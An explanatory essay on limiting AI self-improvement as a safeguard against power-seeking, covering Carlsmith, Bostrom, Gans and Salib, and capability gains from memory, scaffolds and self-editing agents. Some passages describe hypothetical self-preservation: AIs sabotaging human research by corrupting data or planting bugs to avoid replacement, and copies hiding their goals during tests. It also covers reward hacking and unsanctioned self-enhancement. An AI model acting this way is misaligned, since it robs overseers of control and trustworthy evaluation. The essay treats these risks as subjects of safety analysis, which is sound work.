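# Restricting AI self-improvement as a safeguard against power-seeking

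## What the safeguard is and what it is meant to prevent

Restricting self-improvement is a proposed safety measure for advanced AI systems. Developers test a system, judge it safe enough to use, and then keep it from becoming more capable than it was when they tested it. The measure is meant to prevent power-seeking, which means acting to gain or keep influence because it helps with some further aim. When tested, a system may be unable to empty a bank account, copy itself onto another company's computers or talk an official into a bad decision. After a year of learning, it may be able to do all three, and the developers could then no longer rely on the old test results.

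The idea is easy to state and awkward to apply, largely because an AI system has several parts that can change separately.

### The parts of an AI system

An AI assistant that books appointments for a dental clinic has a neural network at its core. The network is a large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers, called weights. During training, the developer runs the network on enormous amounts of text and on practice tasks, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to improve the outputs. After training, a computer at the clinic runs the network with its weights unchanged to produce each reply, which is called inference. The context is the material the network has to work with when it produces a reply. It includes the clinic's instructions, the patient's message and today's calendar, and might include a note from last week that Mr Hall needs a ground-floor room. The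 software around the network is called the scaffold, or harness. It fetches the calendar, stores the notes, sends the emails and runs the network repeatedly until the booking goes through.

If the assistant does better in June than it did in May, the developer may have retrained the network, the notes may have grown longer, or someone may have connected a new tool. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey of the field, similarly separates updates to the underlying model from updates to the scaffold, which it sorts by the component that changes, such as prompts, memory or tools.

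### Carlsmith's account of the danger

Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, is a leading statement of the problem. Carlsmith sets out a six-step argument, from the claim that people will be able to build powerful planning systems by 2070 to the claim that some of these systems will permanently disempower humanity. He first put the probability that all six steps hold at about 5 per cent, an estimate he called subjective and highly unstable. In May 2022 he raised it to more than 10 per cent.

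The systems Carlsmith worries about have three properties. They have advanced capabilities, meaning they outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power in today's world, such as scientific research, hacking, military strategy or persuasion. They plan, meaning they use a model of the world to choose and carry out actions in pursuit of objectives. And they are strategically aware, meaning they can use that model to predict, about as well as a person could, things like what would happen if they had access to more computing power. AlphaGo, the program that plays the board game Go, plans but lacks strategic awareness because it models only the game. Carlsmith abbreviates the combination to "APS", for advanced, planning and strategically aware.

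This definition does not include self-improvement. Carlsmith says that a planning system need not be able to modify itself or learn while in use. He also says that he relies less than some other writers on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build more capable AI systems, which then help build the next. A system could therefore be dangerous when it is first released, and preventing it from improving would leave it just as dangerous. The safeguard can help when the system is tolerable as tested but a more capable version might not be.

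Carlsmith also distinguishes power-seeking from other kinds of failure. He uses "misaligned" only for unintended behaviour that comes from a problem with a system's objectives. A trading system that loses money because it misjudged a share price has failed, but its objectives were not at fault. A system running an electrical grid would be misaligned if faulty objectives led it to supply town A and leave town B dark in certain storms. This could be very harmful, but it would not threaten humanity's future. The system would be far more dangerous if it broke into other computers to work out how to serve town A better, or resisted engineers trying to take it off the grid.

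Carlsmith then sets two standards of safety. A system is fully aligned with respect to power-seeking if it would not seek power in misaligned ways on any input that the laws of physics allow. It is practically aligned if it does not do so on any input that it will in fact receive. A fully aligned system is like a cashier who would never steal, while a system that is only practically aligned is like one who would steal given the chance but never gets one. Carlsmith expects full alignment to be very difficult, and he ultimately cares about practical alignment. Designers can achieve it by making the system behave well across some range of inputs and keeping it from receiving inputs outside that range. The wider the range, the less they have to rely on screening inputs.

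Designers can work on a system's objectives, its capabilities and its circumstances. Alignment research usually focuses on objectives, which are hard to control because training rewards tend to capture only part of what people want. In a boat race, for example, developers rewarded a system for hitting green blocks along the course, and the boat circled, hitting the same blocks repeatedly. Controlling capabilities could mean building a system that is skilled at one kind of science but poor at hacking and persuasion. Circumstances are the options and incentives a system faces. An employer, for instance, pays a contractor for his work but does not give him access to the company's bank account.

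A limit on an AI's self-improvement is a control on its capabilities, but controls on its circumstances depend on that limit too. A contractor who has been denied access to an account may get in anyway after becoming a better hacker, and one who becomes better at avoiding detection has less reason to stay honest.

### The passage on problematic improvements

Carlsmith discusses the safeguard in only three short paragraphs, beginning with an example. If Bob learns how to hack into bank accounts, he becomes more likely to consider plans that involve doing so, and more likely to carry them out. This can happen without Bob becoming greedier, because the money would always have been useful to him and he now has a way to get it. Carlsmith concludes that practical alignment may require controlling how much more capable a system becomes through the inputs it receives.

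In a 2025 essay, part of a series on solving the alignment problem, Carlsmith concedes that some of his earlier work was too vague about the link between incentives and behaviour, and he gives a more detailed account. An agent compares its best "rogue" plan with its best alternative. The comparison depends on how satisfied the agent is with the alternative, how much it wants what the power would bring, how much it dislikes the steps along the way, how averse it is to failing, and how likely it is to succeed. His example is an employee who could steal about $10 million from her company, with roughly even odds of getting away with it. She would have to lie and steal, and then live on the run.

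Suppose that she becomes a much better hacker and her chance of success rises to 95 per cent, while her salary, her conscience and her wish for the money stay the same. Failure would be as unpleasant as before, but its probability has fallen from one in two to one in twenty. Some people in her position would now go ahead, while others would refuse at any odds. On this account, added capability matters most for a system whose good behaviour depended on a poor chance of success, and much less for one that strongly objects to the act itself, unless the process that improved the system also changed its objectives. Carlsmith thinks designers should worry about that as well.

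He next says that improvement seems easier to control if the variables that determine how a system responds to inputs, such as a neural network's weights, stay fixed. Eric Drexler argues in a 2019 report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute that people conflate learning with competence because humans do both at once. An expert who lost the ability to form long-term memories would still be an expert. Drexler says that separating the two is standard practice in AI, where each released version of a system can be a fixed and stable piece of software. Rewards shape a system during reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and error, but play no part in its performance afterwards. Drexler thinks that anyone who forgets this will assume that a highly capable system must also be changeable, and will overlook ways of controlling it.

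Still, Carlsmith claims only that this is "easier". Fixed weights determine how the network responds to a given context, but not what the context will contain or which tools the scaffold will offer. Carlsmith also notes that people may prefer systems that mix learning with work and "remember" previous events, rather than fixed ones, and that the capabilities such systems develop could be difficult to predict and control, especially if nobody understands well how the systems work. Some designs for continual learning, in which a system learns while in use, change the weights. But a system can also remember things without changing its weights. The dental assistant's note about Mr Hall, for example, can be stored in an ordinary text file.

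Carlsmith's definition of alignment covers how a system behaves on its inputs, meaning information that reaches it through the channels its designers intended, such as a text prompt. It does not cover direct changes to the weights, which he compares to brain surgery that nobody would expect a soldier's loyalty to withstand. Retraining a system or scaling up its cognitive resources therefore falls outside the definition. So does a successor, a new model that an earlier model helped to design, train or test, as long as any fault in the successor does not stem from the earlier model's objectives. Carlsmith says that people will ultimately have to make sure that outside interventions do not produce a power-seeking version either, but he treats this as a separate problem.

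That is a reasonable way to define alignment, since it separates how a system behaves from what others might turn it into, but it is a poor boundary for a safeguard. The dental assistant might learn to defeat passwords from a manual that arrives in its inbox, which is an input, or the developer might train the next version on the same manual, which is an outside intervention. The patients' records are equally exposed in both cases. A system that updates its own weights from its daily conversations fits neither description neatly, and Carlsmith grants that such lines may be hard to draw. The discussion below covers both kinds of improvement.

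### Three meanings of "self-improvement"

The word "self-improvement" is also ambiguous, because people use it for three different processes. A system may deliberately enhance itself, by obtaining more computing power or rewriting its own code, because a more capable system would better achieve its aims. A system may also improve as a by-product of its work, without planning to, as the dental assistant does when it accumulates notes. Or developers may use the current model to help build the next one, by having it write code and run experiments.

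Technical writing does not always distinguish between kinds of self-improvement. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey, argues that terms such as self-refine, self-play and self-train have multiplied faster than the concepts behind them. A model that corrects a mistake in its draft and an agent that rewrites its own codebase both count as self-improving. The survey sorts methods by what they improve. Some produce gains that last for a single task or build up outside the base weights, some produce gains that persist in the weights, and some automate AI research, where improvement compounds across systems rather than within one.

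In 2015 the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy classified self-improvement by depth, in a scheme that *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) summarises. At the lowest level, a program alters its own code, as some computer viruses do, without necessarily getting better at anything. In weak recursive self-improvement, a system improves its performance within a fixed method, with diminishing returns. In strong recursive self-improvement, the system gets better at improving itself. According to the same paper, no deployed system has convincingly reached the strong form. Neither scheme considers whether the system was trying to become more capable, so neither distinguishes deliberate enhancement from improvement that is a by-product.

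Much of the discussion of risk has focused on a machine that rewrites itself, although the original idea was broader. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good proposed that sufficiently capable machines could help design still more capable ones. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that this describes a feedback process in technology, which can involve people, AI agents, automated tests and computing infrastructure together. Drexler had made the stronger claim that self-transforming agents have "no natural role" in the process, because AI research consists of loosely connected tasks, such as designing chips or building benchmarks, and none of them requires one system that can do everything. AI research might produce such an agent, and it might be dangerous, but the research does not need one.

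*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) treats recursive self-improvement as a property of AI systems and research as a whole. It examines when a small gain in AI research ability raises later research productivity enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of further progress. Beyond this threshold, the process amplifies itself. In this model, the threshold does not correspond to any particular level of intelligence, so a test of one system's abilities could not locate it without information about the research around that system.

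The form of AI self-improvement that already exists is developers using their own models to help build the next ones. Béchard's *Are We Seeing the First Steps Toward AI Superintelligence?* quotes Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, as saying in October 2025 that the field did not yet have "self-improving AI" but did have AI that "improves bits of the next AI". Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, defines recursive self-improvement as an AI system designing and developing its own successor fully autonomously, and says that the company is not there yet. By then, its Claude models could match or outperform skilled people at running a well-specified experiment, but people were still much better at choosing which goals to pursue. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) uses the term more loosely and holds that weak loops, with people still involved, are arguably already at work.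 A law against "recursive self-improvement" would forbid nothing that Anthropic says it does today if it used the company's definition, but might forbid a good deal of ordinary AI research if it used the looser one.

A restriction meant to keep a system no more capable than it was when people tested it has to cover all three kinds of improvement. Bob's skill is equally dangerous whether he sought it out, picked it up at work or learned it on a course his employer paid for. But the three kinds need different rules.

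Deliberate self-enhancement is the easiest kind of improvement to forbid, but banning it may achieve the least. Carlsmith lists gaining unauthorised capabilities and training new AI systems among his examples of power-seeking, so if a system is caught doing either against its designers' intentions, the failure the ban was meant to prevent has probably already happened. Improvement can also occur as a by-product in a system that behaves well. Because there is then no forbidden act to look for, someone has to measure what the system can now do. When developers make the improvements, the rule has to apply to people and companies. They have strong incentives to upgrade their models, which an outright ban would prevent, so requiring new tests before each new version goes into use is more plausible.

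## Whether a power-seeking system would try to improve itself

A ban on deliberate self-improvement matters most if capable systems would tend to seek it. Many writers on AI risk think they would, because greater ability helps with nearly any goal. A newer, opposing view is that a clever enough system would be reluctant to improve itself, because the improved version might act against it.

Words like "afraid" and "want" are common in this debate. *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024), by the legal scholar Peter Salib, treats them as metaphors. A system that plans in pursuit of an objective will act as if it had fears and wants, whether or not it has them.

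### The case for expecting it

The classic argument that an AI system would try to improve itself comes from the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007). He considers a system that looks ahead and picks the actions most likely to achieve its goals. Such a system can change its own software or hardware. In the published version, Omohundro (2008) points out that these changes last, so a good one helps the system for its entire future. A chess program that spends a day making its search twice as fast will play better in every game afterwards. Omohundro calls the tendency to make such changes a "drive", meaning that a system will have it unless its designers explicitly counteract it.

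The philosopher Nick Bostrom gives a more careful account in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), which he calls instrumental convergence. An instrumental goal is one that an agent pursues because it helps with something else. Bostrom argues that some instrumental goals help with so many different final goals that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. His list includes survival, resources and cognitive enhancement, meaning improvements in an agent's reasoning and knowledge. He dislikes the word "drive" for these goals because people can pursue an instrumental goal, such as filling in a tax return, without having a drive to do it.

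Neither writer sets out the argument for self-improvement in quite this form, but it needs four premises:

1. The system chooses its actions by how well it expects them to serve its goals.
2. Greater ability would help it to achieve those goals.
3. It knows of some way to become more capable.
4. The expected gain exceeds the cost, including any risk that the change will alter its goals.

The conclusion is that the system will try to become more capable unless something counteracts the tendency. People still make this claim. *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says that AIs able to improve themselves probably will, and that they may not change in ways people would like.

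A capable system could surely find some way to improve, if only by keeping better notes. The other premises are less secure.

### When more ability is worth having

Bostrom says that whether an agent has reason to improve its own cognition depends on its situation. An agent with reliable expert advice may have little use for more intelligence. Learning takes time and effort, and knowledge takes up storage and computing power. Some agents may even want to remain ignorant of particular facts. Not every flaw in reasoning is worth fixing, either. A bookmaker can take money from an agent whose probabilities are inconsistent by offering it bets that each look good but together guarantee a loss, but an agent that never bets has little to fear from this. Bostrom gives the sea squirt as an example of an animal that can do with less intelligence. Its larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches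 itself permanently, and then digests part of its own brain.

The dental assistant may be in a similar position. If it already books nearly every appointment patients ask for, knowing more chemistry would not help it.

Still, a system with a modest goal may keep seeking resources. Bostrom imagines an agent whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it could use more resources to check the count again and again. Each check would add less confidence than the one before, but an agent with no better use for its resources would keep checking. Whether a system stops therefore depends on what else it could do with its resources, as well as on the size of its goal.

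Bostrom is confident that an agent would value enhancement very highly in at least one special case, where its goals have almost no upper limit and it is in a position to become the first superintelligence, perhaps gaining a decisive advantage over everyone else. A booking assistant is far from this case. The systems that worry Carlsmith are closer to it, though his definition does not require unlimited goals.

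Whether a system would try to improve itself also depends on how much it could gain by doing so. *Don't Fear the Reaper* (2017) argues that Bostrom's catastrophe depends on an agent rapidly getting better at predicting its environment through self-modification, and uses a Bayesian model of a reasoning agent to argue that such improvement has important limits. The general point is plausible, since a forecaster with one thermometer cannot do much better by thinking harder. But a forecaster who understood the problem would look for more thermometers, so such limits might only redirect the system's efforts toward getting more data.

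### From usefulness to pursuit

In *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad divides Bostrom's thesis into two claims. "Goal Realization" is the claim that certain things would raise an agent's chances of achieving a wide range of goals. "Goal Pursuit" is the claim that a wide range of agents are likely to pursue those things. The first doesn't imply the second, because an agent may never pursue something that would be useful to it. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. The argument that AI threatens humanity's existence depends on a much stronger claim, which Thorstad calls "Catastrophic Goal Pursuit", that agents would pursue these things far enough to permanently disempower humanity.

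Thorstad examines two sets of formal results meant to support the argument. In a 2015 model by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares, a superintelligent agent moves resources between regions of the universe and adds up the value it places on each region's condition. The agent will strip a region it is indifferent to whenever doing so yields more value elsewhere, and will strip a region it cares about by at most some amount *c* whenever the gain elsewhere exceeds *c*. Thorstad finds this plausible and unsurprising, and gives the example that he cares little for the welfare of coffee beans and grinds them up every morning. The model doesn't specify how much weight designers will give to the region where people live, and with a large enough weight the agent would prefer to move resources into that region.

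Alexander Turner and colleagues published a more sophisticated set of theorems in 2021. Their agent moves from state to state and collects a reward in each, and a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. They define the power of a state *s* as

Power(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here R(s) is the reward in *s*, V*(s, γ) is the total discounted reward from *s* onwards if the agent acts optimally, and E is the average over the reward functions the agent might have. The fraction in front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1. Power in this sense is the ability to do well later, averaged over possible goals.

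Turner and colleagues prove that if one state offers every pattern of future visits that another does, perhaps after relabelling states, it has at least as much power on "most" reward functions. "Most" means that if we take any beliefs about the rewards and shuffle the rewards among the states in every possible way, at least as many shufflings favour the first state as the second. An agent that has been switched off has only one future, so most shufflings favour staying on. Thorstad does not discuss self-improvement, but it fits the model easily because an upgraded system can usually reach more states than the old one could.

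However, developers do not shuffle rewards at random. Thorstad imagines an agent that could help an old lady, insult her, mug her or murder her. Most shufflings favour something other than helping, but this is no reason to expect a moderately decent agent to harm her. He also replaces the "off" state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave, where it might count sheep. If Dreamland is big enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. A sophisticated agent might treat all these states as much the same, in which case counting states is a poor guide to what it will do. Or it might go there, which would give designers an easy way to retire it. Counting the states that an upgrade opens up is no better as evidence that a system will seek the upgrade.

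This criticism weakens the theorems more than it weakens the expectation of self-improvement. Thorstad asks for evidence that systems would disempower humanity, but the safeguard addresses a much smaller change, because even a moderate gain in capability makes a system's test results out of date. The scruples that stop Thorstad from robbing banks may not prevent self-improvement either, since a robbery has victims and self-improvement has none yet. A system with decent values might improve itself to do its job better. A clear prohibition would give such a system a reason to refrain, so it is worth stating even if it would not stop a system with worse values.

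### Gans's paperclip maker

Omohundro himself noticed a problem with the remaining premise, which concerns the downsides of self-improvement. In a 2008 talk, published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he warns that a change that subtly altered a system's goals could make it behave badly, by its current goals, for the rest of its existence. For example, an agent that loves books might end up burning them. He therefore expects systems to study themselves closely before making changes. Bostrom similarly thinks that agents have reason to protect their final goals. So the theory that predicts self-improvement also predicts caution about it, and the economist Joshua Gans has tried to show that this caution can keep a system from improving itself.

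Gans (2018), in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence*, models an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips, a standard example of a harmless-sounding goal that could consume the world. The AI lives in a "jungle economy", where agents with more strength can take everything from agents with less. People's strengths run from 0 to 1, and *f(s)* describes how much people of strength *s* own. The AI starts at strength 0 and can raise its strength to *y* at a cost of *c(y)*. It then has this much left for paperclips:

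∫₀ʸ f(s) ds − c(y)

The integral adds up everything owned by people weaker than the AI. If every increase in strength gains the AI more resources than it uses, the AI increases its strength to the maximum and takes everything. It has to rob the weakest people first, because it needs their resources for the next increase.

So far, the AI can simply buy strength, but Gans then adds two assumptions. The first is that an AI can improve itself only by employing other AIs with specialised goals. The second is that gaining power takes an AI that specialises in it. He bases the first on the old economic argument that people get more done when they divide up work, including mental work.

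If the paperclip AI activated a power-gathering AI, the new AI would spend everything on gaining more power and soon become stronger than the paperclip AI, which would end up making no paperclips. The paperclip AI can make at least some if it leaves the power-gatherer switched off. Gans concludes that no AI would activate a power-gatherer unless it was one itself.

Gans doubts that it would work for the paperclip AI to give its helper the goal of handing over whatever the helper seized. The helper could never be certain that it had finished, so it would keep gathering power just in case, using up resources that the paperclip AI would rather turn into paperclips.

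The result covers only one kind of improvement. The paperclip AI still switches on research AIs, for example to find a way of turning wood into metal, because it can withhold resources from them. This is a large exception for anyone who wants to restrict self-improvement. Gans treats research and power as separate lines of work, but Carlsmith lists scientific research, along with hacking and persuasion, among the abilities that bring real power. If a research AI discovered how to break encryption, the paperclip AI could become stronger without using an AI that gathers power.

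Gans also acknowledges that his argument depends heavily on improvement creating a separate agent. If a single system could learn and change while holding itself to its original goal, his AI would again be free to take everything. He says his paper cannot settle whether such a system is possible.

### Salib's alignment problem for AIs

Salib thinks Gans's assumptions are too contestable and tries to reach a similar conclusion without them. He argues that a more capable, improved AI might not share the original AI's goals, which is the same problem people face with AI in general.

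Suppose a paperclip AI builds a better one and copies its own objective into it. If the objective counts only the clips that each AI makes itself, the new AI is a competitor. The original could give both systems a single shared objective, or retrain itself so that there is only ever one system. But the goals might still differ, because a trained system may not pursue the objective used to train it, a problem researchers call goal misgeneralisation. In one experiment that Salib describes, developers rewarded a system for opening chests, each of which required a key. Chests always outnumbered keys during training, and the system learned to collect every key. When the developers put it in a setting with twice as many keys as chests, it still collected them all, although half were useless.

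An AI trained to make paperclips might come to value bending metal, because bending metal earned it rewards. A successor trained for the same objective might discover casting and come to value that instead. The successor would be better at making paperclips, but disastrous by the original's values, because it would use up metal the original wanted to bend. The original also couldn't easily copy its own goal into the successor, because training spreads such goals across billions of weights that are extremely hard to interpret.

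Salib argues that a system's willingness to improve itself depends on the order in which it gains three abilities: improving itself, recognising the danger of doing so, and aligning an improved version with its own goals. If it can improve itself before it recognises the danger, it will do so for a while and then stop. If it learns to align successors before it can build them, it has no need to refrain.

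Salib expects AIs to recognize the danger of self-improvement before they can improve themselves, and to be able to improve themselves before they can solve alignment. Deliberate improvement seems to require understanding the danger, and there are probably many more ways to build a capable system than an aligned one. Human abilities suggest the same order, since most people can follow the argument for AI risk, a small number can advance the field, and nobody has solved alignment. He therefore predicts that progress will level off at roughly human ability, at least if AIs get to decide. If alignment turned out to be easier than improvement, he adds, people could expect to solve it soon.

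Progress so far gives little evidence of what models would choose "if AIs have their way". Anthropic's models were already helping to build their successors in June 2026, but people still chose the goals. Salib sets aside tool-like systems that people use to improve AI, though he thinks they could be a serious danger.

Competition could also push AIs into improving themselves against their own wishes, as it seems to push companies. Salib thinks AIs might cooperate more easily than companies, because they might be able to read one another's code and the first few able to improve themselves would have few partners to negotiate with. He also suggests that they might stop people from improving AI, by corrupting research data, planting bugs or damaging hardware. They would have a selfish reason to do so, since people tend to stop running old models when better ones arrive. Salib presents this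 as a way AIs might save humanity from itself. But it should not reassure anyone worried about power-seeking, because a system that sabotages its developers' work to avoid being replaced is already dangerous, even if it never becomes more capable.

### Improvements that create no rival

Gans's and Salib's arguments are strongest for changes large enough to produce something like a new mind. Many improvements are smaller. The dental assistant doesn't create a new mind that might turn against it when it writes a note about Mr Hall, connects to a second calendar or takes twice as long over each reply.

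Salib considers faster hardware a relatively limited and low-risk improvement. He thinks people would have a good chance of noticing, since the AI might have to build a semiconductor factory, and he adds that a mind running at enormous speed might develop new priorities. But renting computers is much easier than building a factory, and elsewhere in the paper Salib supposes that a capable AI might have access to additional hardware through the internet. His argument about exact copies is stronger. If an AI's goal is to do the metal-bending itself, a copy with the same goal is a competitor, and large groups often behave in ways that none of their members intended. A system could reduce these risks by making copies that shut down after an hour's work.

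Turchin (2018), in *Levels of Self-Improvement in AI and their Implications for AI Safety*, argues that many small optimisations, combined with learning, could produce a mild form of superintelligence without recursive self-improvement. He divides improvement into the levels of hardware, learning, code and goals, and accepts that returns diminish at each one. He also accepts that recursive self-improvement has difficulties of its own, including a "parent-child problem".

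A system might be willing to risk larger changes as well. It could alter a copy, test it, and go back to the original if the copy's goals had drifted. Salib, posting on the AI Alignment Forum as petersalib, replies that the altered system would not want to revert. This is a good answer if the system has altered itself, but a weaker one if an unaltered original can still shut the copy down. Even then, a clever copy might hide its real goals during the test, which human developers also worry about. If a system did learn to preserve its goals through an upgrade, people would benefit only if those goals were good.

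Forgoing self-improvement also carries risks for the system. Suppose it expects its developers to replace it within months, leaving its goals a 10% chance of surviving if it does nothing. If it upgrades itself, the successor has a 50% chance of sharing those goals. Even without solving alignment, the system makes its goals five times as likely to survive by upgrading, before counting anything the successor could do with its extra ability.

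Some systems may have no reason to preserve their goals. An assistant whose only goal is to finish today's bookings loses nothing if tomorrow's version has a different goal. It would have little reason to avoid an upgrade, but also little reason to seek one that would help only next year.

Bostrom, Gans, Salib and Thorstad mostly reason about hypothetical agents, and none reports a trial that gave a working model an unrequested chance to become more capable. Salib did find that GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, could readily explain why one AI might fear another, but a model that can explain an argument need not act on it. A more informative trial would give a model an ordinary task and access to an upgrade, such as extra computing time or a way to edit its own instructions. Experimenters could vary whether the upgrade helped with the task and whether it was forbidden. If the model took upgrades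 only when they helped, that would fit Bostrom's account. If it took upgrades it had been told not to take, developers would have a more urgent problem.

### If the motive is weak

Omohundro expects a capable system with a strong motive to improve itself to work against any barrier its developers put up. If they denied it access to its own machine code, it would look for another way to reach it. If they gave it a revulsion to changing itself, it might build a separate agent to run the improved computations, or add a new layer of software on top of the old one and improve that instead. He considers it hopeless to try to stop such systems from improving, and would rather make sure that improved systems behave well.

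If a system has only a weak motive to improve itself, ordinary access controls might be enough, because a system with no interest in getting past a barrier will not search it for gaps. But developers would need to know that the motive was weak in the particular system they were releasing, since even if ninety-nine systems hold back, one that does not will become more capable.

A system with no motive to improve itself could still become more capable than its tests showed if it learns while in use or its developer retrains it. If most improvement happens in these ways, developers should shift some effort from catching systems that try to improve themselves to retesting systems that have changed.

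## Improvement while the weights stay fixed

Carlsmith expects improvement to be easier to control when a system's weights stay fixed. But the dental assistant could still get much better at its job, or at something nobody wants it to do, without any change to its weights since the test.

The improvement can come from examples in the context, from written memory, from new tools and scaffolds, or from more computing time.

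### Examples in the context

Suppose the clinic starts working with an insurer that has its own codes for dental treatments. The developer could retrain the network on the codes, but pasting ten old claims, with the correct codes, into the assistant's instructions would be cheaper. The assistant would then probably code a new claim correctly. Researchers call this in-context learning, or few-shot prompting when the context includes a handful of solved examples. The examples change the network's calculation because they are part of its input, but they don't change its weights, so the assistant loses the ability if the clinic deletes the examples.

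In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) used other researchers' results to estimate how much it helps to include a few solved examples with each question. On SuperGLUE, a test of language understanding, the examples helped as much as training the model with more than 26 times the computing power. The benefit was smaller on other tests. The examples also increased the computing power needed for each answer, by a factor of between 5 and 50 in three cases, because the network has to process them every time.

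This route requires no engineering skill or access to the weights. It is open to anyone who can get the assistant to read a text, including a stranger who emails it a manual on defeating passwords. The developer cannot test the assistant on every manual, and some may not exist yet.

### Written memory and stored skills

A system can also write its own examples. In Reflexion, a method from 2023, an agent that fails a task writes a comment on what went wrong and reads it before trying again. Voyager, from the same year, is an agent that plays the video game Minecraft. When it writes a program that works, such as one for mining iron, it saves the program in a library for later use. *A Survey of Agentic Reasoning for Large Language Models* (2026) identifies two mechanisms behind this kind of improvement, which are feedback on how well the agent did and a memory that it keeps for later tasks.

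*ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) describes a more recent system, which keeps a bank of notes that starts out empty. Before each task, the software finds the notes most similar to the task and adds them to the agent's instructions. After the agent's attempt, a language model reads the record, judges whether the attempt succeeded and writes several new notes, which the software adds to the bank. Each note has a title, a one-sentence description and a lesson, which may be a strategy that worked or a mistake to avoid. Nobody gives the agent the correct answers at any point.

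Ouyang and colleagues tested the system on WebArena, where agents carry out tasks on websites such as online shops and discussion forums. The notes raised the success rate of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash from 40.5 to 48.8 per cent, of Gemini 2.5 Pro from 46.7 to 53.9 per cent, and of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 41.7 to 46.3 per cent. The agents also needed fewer steps. On SWE-bench Verified, where agents fix real bugs in public software projects, Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 54.0 to 57.4 per cent. These averages include the early tasks, when the bank held few or no notes, so the agents were probably better by the end than the averages suggest.

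The evidence that the lessons carry over to unfamiliar work is weaker. The test included only 29 WebArena tasks that involve several websites. Gemini 2.5 Pro went from solving two of them to solving four (6.9 to 13.8 per cent), and each of the other models solved just one more than before.

The process needed little supervision. The model that judged the attempts was right only 72.7 per cent of the time, and the agent did about equally well with simulated judges whose accuracy ranged from 70 to 90 per cent. An assistant could therefore improve on the job even if no person checked its work and it often misjudged that work itself.

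Memory does not always help. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored slightly lower on WebArena with an older system that stored only successful routines than with no memory. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) also found that giving an agent more relevant experience did not consistently raise its scores. How a system edits its notes matters too. A model that keeps rewriting all its notes tends to lose the details, so Agentic Context Engineering, a method from 2025, makes small, itemised changes to a growing "playbook".

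People can read written memory, which helps anyone trying to control a system. A developer can search the notes for anything about passwords, or delete them all and get back the system that passed the test. But deleting them all would also erase the note that Mr Hall needs a ground-floor room, and the clinic would have to tell the assistant again.

### Tools and scaffolds

A network that only produces text cannot test a program it has written. If the scaffold lets the network run the program, the network can use the error message to fix the mistake.

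*How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé, 2026) compared two ways of running the same model on MLE-bench, a set of machine-learning competitions. In one, the model received a description of the task and the data and had to reply with a complete program. If the program crashed, the scaffold returned the error message and prompted the model for another version. In the other, the model could open files, run code and look for faults itself. Both had a six-hour limit. Direct access to files and code greatly improved the results of two frontier models, GLM 5.2 and Kimi K3, and also helped a weaker model, Gemma 4. It had a larger effect than any other change the researchers tried.

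The scaffold can affect scores nearly as much as the model does. *Beyond the Model* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared published scores on SWE-bench Verified. The best and worst scaffolds for the same model were 19.4 percentage points apart, while the gap between different Claude models on the same scaffold was 22.8 points. A survey, *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 52.8 per cent of the tasks with a minimal scaffold and 63.2 per cent with one that had more tools. These scores come from different teams, so other differences in how they ran the tests may account for some of the gaps.

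Even a small change to an agent's prompt can improve its performance. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* compared two nearly identical prompts for an agent. The revised prompt raised average scores in all four trials on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games, and in seven of eight comparisons on a maze test. Changes on Terminal-Bench, which tests work at a computer's command line, were small and mixed. The improved agent also processed more text, and the paper leaves open whether it did better because it used its information and tools well, did more computing, or both.

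A scaffold is ordinary software, and language models can write software. An agent can therefore work on its own scaffold.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, built a coding agent that does this. The name refers to the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change is an improvement. Such proofs are impossible in practice for nearly any change, so Zhang and colleagues test each new version instead. They keep many variants, as in Darwinian evolution, and new versions can be built from any of them.

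The search begins with one simple agent, which has a tool for running commands and a tool for editing files. It then repeats these steps:

1. The search program picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents.
2. A separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the record of a task that the parent failed and proposes one general improvement.
3. The parent edits its own code to make the improvement, which produces a new agent.
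4. The search program tests the new agent on ten coding tasks, and then on more if it does well enough.
5. If the new agent can still edit code, the program adds it to the archive, even if it scored worse than its parent.

The program picks parents at random, but not with equal chances. Each agent's chance is proportional to

w = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + n)

where α is the agent's score, from 0 to 1, and n is the number of its children that can still edit code. The first factor favours high scores, and the second favours agents that the search has not yet explored much. An agent that scores 50 per cent and has four working children has a weight of 0.1. An agent that scores 20 per cent and has none has a weight of about 0.05, so the program is half as likely to pick it. No agent's chance falls to zero unless its score is perfect.

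After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0 per cent of the SWE-bench Verified tasks in the trial, up from 20.0 per cent. On Polyglot, a test of programming in several languages, the score rose from 14.0 to 38.0 per cent on a sample of 50 tasks, and from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent on the full test. The full test is a better guide because the best agent was selected by its score on the sample, and some of that score was probably luck.

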